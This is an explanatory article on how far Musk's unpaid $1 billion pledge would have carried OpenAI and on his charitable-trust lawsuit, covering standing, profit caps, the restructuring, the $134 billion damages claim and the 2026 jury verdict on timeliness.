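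How far $1 billion would have gone depends on which estimate of OpenAI's needs one uses.

| Estimate | Cost | What $1 billion would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spending in 2018 | $51.5 million a year | About 19 years |
| Brockman's upper limit for 2018 | $150 million a year | Nearly 7 years |
| Sutskever's upper limit for AGI hardware | $10 billion in total | One-tenth |
| Musk's view in December 2018 | "Billions per year" | Six months at most, at $2 billion or more a year |

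The 19-year figure is unrealistic because OpenAI's spending was growing fast, by 80 per cent in 2018. If it had kept growing at that rate, a $1 billion fund available from the start would have run out in 2022. Using the average growth rate for 2017 and 2018 gives the same year. The full commitment might have let OpenAI put off taking investors for about three years, or less if the money had encouraged it to spend faster.

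Three years would have let the founders reject Musk's terms without risking the payroll, and approach Microsoft later with more research to show and less need for cash. The shortage threatened OpenAI's ability to plan and bargain before it slowed the research. In November 2017, weeks after Musk stopped donating, Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

OpenAI also had reasons besides funding for the change. In the same notes, Brockman ranked a for-profit with suitable controls above a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding". One attraction was that a company could offer employees shares. A charity has none to give, though donations could have raised salaries. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, and its rivals could offer stock as well as salaries.

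At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged the claim that OpenAI needed investors, pointing out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion from donors. Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy. He was referring to the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company by 2026, not the cash that OpenAI needed in 2019. A better comparison is the $13 billion that Microsoft eventually invested, which is more than four times Molo's Stanford figure and 13 times the original commitment. Receiving the full $1 billion could have delayed the search for investors and improved the nonprofit's terms, but it would not have paid for the computing that OpenAI later bought.

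## What the donations meant in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued over the $38 million he had given. The unpaid part of the $1 billion pledge came up mainly as an argument against him. If his money was an ordinary gift, OpenAI could spend it on anything within its charitable mission. If he gave it for a specific purpose, the law might treat it as a charitable trust, which is a duty to use property for that purpose. OpenAI might then have broken that duty by building a profit-making company.

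Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024, and withdrew the case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August. Musk and xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI. US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them and left the competition claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims, for a later phase. In October 2025 Musk dropped his last contract claim.

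The trial in Oakland ran from 27 April to 18 May 2026. The jury heard two claims against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). In a third claim, Musk accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The charitable trust claim depended on whether Musk had donated for a specific purpose, whether he was entitled to enforce that purpose, whether OpenAI had departed from it, and whether he had sued in time.

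### Whether the gifts had strings attached

Money given to a hospital for its general purposes does not create a trust, but money given to it for medical research does. Both sides took this distinction from the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Trusts.

Musk said he donated on the conditions that OpenAI would make its technology open source and stay a nonprofit. His lawyer relied on the October 2015 exchange in which Musk told Altman that governance was critical. Weeks later Altman wrote back about a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk also testified that Altman had reassured him when the founders discussed a possible for-profit, Quartz (2026) reported.

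At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported.

In its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's terms only repeated the charity's published aims, which apply to every gift it receives. Its tax returns and audited accounts had reported no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and had not objected. OpenAI's founding certificate was also loosely worded, committing the charity to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020, OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute".

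OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness at the trial to describe specific restrictions on Musk's donations, and none did, according to a TechCrunch recap quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). The witnesses included three of Musk's own associates: his money manager Jared Birchall, his chief of staff Sam Teller, and Shivon Zilis. A donor who cared about a condition would normally have mentioned it to the person handling the payments, though Musk and Altman could have agreed terms without telling any of the three.

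In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She sent the claim to trial in January 2026 and gave her reasons in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. She rejected the idea that a donor must ask for something beyond the charity's existing mission to create a trust. A gift to a research hospital for medical research creates one, she reasoned, even though the hospital already does that research. That left the jury to decide, as a question of fact, whether Musk had attached his two terms to his donations.

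### Gifts through intermediaries

OpenAI also argued that Musk could not enforce a trust because he was not legally the donor. The grants had come from YC.org and the donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, so OpenAI said that if anyone had created a trust, it was those three organisations.

OpenAI relied mainly on a 2022 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A donor had sued Charles Schwab's charitable fund over the fees it took from his account, and the court held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. OpenAI's lawyers added that no court had ever let someone who gave through such a fund sue the recipient charity for breach of trust.

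Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk did not lose standing to sue by donating through intermediaries. He had kept and used the right to advise the funds where to send his money, and he was suing the charity that received it. The donor in the Schwab case, by contrast, had complained about fees, over which he had kept no rights. She added that the opposite rule would make a large number of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

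Musk's agreements with the funds described his gifts to them as unconditional, which allowed him to take a tax deduction. Her ruling leaves unclear how the same money could carry two conditions when the funds passed it to OpenAI. She seems to have been content to let the jury decide what he had asked for.

Gonzalez Rogers also relied on a change in trust law. An older version of the Restatement barred donors from suing to enforce charitable trusts and left the job mostly to state attorneys general. The 2012 version allows donors to sue. OpenAI said California had never adopted the change, but she found that its courts had been moving toward it for years. The change mattered because Musk had asked to sue on behalf of California's attorney general and been turned down.

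### Whether OpenAI departed from the purpose

The nonprofit had spent nearly all its donations by the end of 2018, so little cash was left to misuse, and Musk's case depended on what the money had bought. After creating the new company in 2019, OpenAI transferred to it "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all of its employees, according to the order published by FindLaw. However, the nonprofit's tax returns show it was still paying several technical staff in 2020. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

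Molo's best evidence of intent was Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He also wrote that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit under his control and later a merger with Tesla. This weakens his claim that staying a nonprofit was a condition of his gifts, but doesn't defeat it, because a donor may propose changing a charity's structure and still object when others do it without him.

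The profit caps were central to Musk's account of the breach, because returns above them were supposed to go to the nonprofit. Evidence in the lawsuit showed that investors as a group had to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got any of the excess.

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
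| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 |

Musk argued that the 2023 deal removed the caps. Technically, the deal kept a cap for Microsoft, but that cap would more than double by January 2028. The caps ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and investors received ordinary shares.

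The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, came out of that restructuring with a stake then worth about $130 billion, or 26 per cent of the company. Whether it gained depends on how much money the company eventually makes. If the caps on investors' returns had totalled exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $250 billion and everything after that, whereas a 26 per cent stake pays something from the start. On that assumption, the caps would have been better for the charity once returns passed about $338 billion. The real break-even point was higher, because the caps totalled more than $250 billion and each new investor added to them.

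By the time of the trial, the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, about 1,500 times all the donations OpenAI had received up to 2021. The defence repeatedly told jurors that this made the nonprofit one of the best-funded in the world. The stake's value is a strong defence against the accusation that Altman and Brockman looted the charity, but a weaker one against the trust claim, because a donor who paid for open research at a nonprofit did not ask for shares in a company.

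Critics of the restructuring objected more to who controls the foundation's stake in OpenAI than to its size. The foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of more than 60 organisations that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the foundation was a real one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasted the arrangement with that of California's nonprofit health insurers, whose charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards when the insurers became companies in the 1990s.

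Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has defended the close link, arguing that the foundation's stake, and so its money for charity, grows with the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring with conditions on oversight. Most of the $130 billion existed only on paper, and the foundation's first large round of grants, in December 2025, totaled $40.5 million. The foundation has also pledged an initial $25 billion for health and making society more resilient to AI. As with the 2015 commitment, OpenAI would not give a timetable for this pledge.

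### Whether Musk sued in time

A claim for breach of charitable trust must be brought within three years of when the claimant discovers the wrong or has good reason to. Musk's claim was therefore too late if he had reached that point before 5 August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cut-off for that claim was August 2022. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was 14 November 2021, devtake reported.

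Musk said OpenAI had changed gradually and that he realised what had happened only after Microsoft's $10 billion deal, which became public around the start of 2023. Some evidence supported him. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new company had been warned they "should never expect a profit". Nothing in the evidence suggested that Altman had told him how high the caps on investors' profits were or how much of the nonprofit's property had moved to the company.

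OpenAI could point to many earlier warnings. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. Microsoft announced its first $1 billion in July 2019. In September 2020, eleven months before the cut-off, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". This strongly suggests he no longer believed the charity was keeping to its original purpose.

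### How OpenAI used the unpaid billion

OpenAI's lawyers used the shortfall between the pledge and the donations to undermine Musk's portrayal of himself as the founder who had paid for everything. In their motion, they put the announcement's "committed $1 billion" close to the $133.2 million that OpenAI received. OpenAI did not ask the jury to make Musk pay the rest of the billion, and his trust claim did not depend on whether it was paid.

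When William Savitt raised the shortfall at the trial, Musk said that he had lost trust in the team around 2017 and that his reputation and ideas had value. "Without me, it would not exist," he told the court, according to Bloomberg. Both parts of the answer created legal problems for him. If he stopped paying in 2017 because he distrusted Altman and Brockman, he was already suspicious four years before the cut-off. In a sworn deposition before the trial, he said he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled." Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that a suspicion was not enough to decide the case without a trial, but the jury could still give it weight.

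Musk's name and ideas posed a difficulty because only property can be held in trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that a donor's time, advice and reputation are not property, however valuable they are, but Musk's damages claim relied heavily on these contributions.

### From $38 million to $134 billion

Musk sought disgorgement, a remedy that takes away what a wrongdoer gained instead of repaying what the victim lost. His expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, therefore had to estimate how much of OpenAI's value came from Musk.

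Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines* describes Wazzan's method. Wazzan multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the share that the nonprofit owned, then attributed 50 to 75 per cent of the result, or between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion, to Musk. Those figures imply that he valued the nonprofit's stake at between $131 billion and $146 billion. A similar calculation for Microsoft added between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion, bringing the total to between about $79 billion and $134 billion, or up to around 3,500 times what Musk gave.

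The calculation depended almost entirely on the 50 to 75 per cent share attributed to Musk. According to AI-Radar's *Musk vs. OpenAI*, Wazzan based this share on Musk's donations, the shares the founders had proposed giving him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his non-monetary contributions. Musk had provided only 29 per cent of the nonprofit's donations up to 2021, so much of his share had to come from the other factors. The 2017 proposal is especially questionable as a factor because Musk and his co-founders never agreed on it.

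OpenAI's lawyers objected that Wazzan treated Musk, a donor, as a shareholder. Wazzan admitted in his deposition that he had no reason to think Musk expected a financial return, as Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* reported. The lawyers also objected that he had not weighed anyone else's contribution, including that of the people who invented ChatGPT. He had testified, "I don't need to know all the other people." The second objection seems decisive, because nobody can work out one person's share of a joint achievement without considering what the others did.

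Some reporters gave higher totals. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) used $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a CNBC figure of up to $180 billion. These totals may reflect the rise in OpenAI's value, since 75 per cent of a $200 billion stake is $150 billion, and adding Microsoft's part brings the total to about $175 billion. This explanation is a guess, and Wazzan was still using $134 billion when he testified on 18 May.

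In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* described the damages Musk sought as payable to him. OpenAI attacked the idea of moving billions from a nonprofit to a donor who had become a competitor. By closing arguments, Musk was asking for the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. This answered the objection but made the calculation stranger, because most of the sum was a percentage of what the nonprofit already owned. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring.

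### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and had a verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They found unanimously that Musk had brought his claims too late. Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. The verdict interrupted Wazzan, who was an hour into his testimony to the judge about damages.

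The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She accepted its verdict at once, saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts carried restrictions or whether OpenAI had broken them.

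Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while Savitt insisted it was substantive. Savitt has a point, because the jurors had to reject Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing. But they could have rejected it and still believed that Altman and Brockman had wronged him.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings on such questions. OpenAI still stated on its website in November 2026 that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. That probably refers to Gonzalez Rogers adopting it, as no Ninth Circuit ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would have to prove that his $38 million came with conditions.
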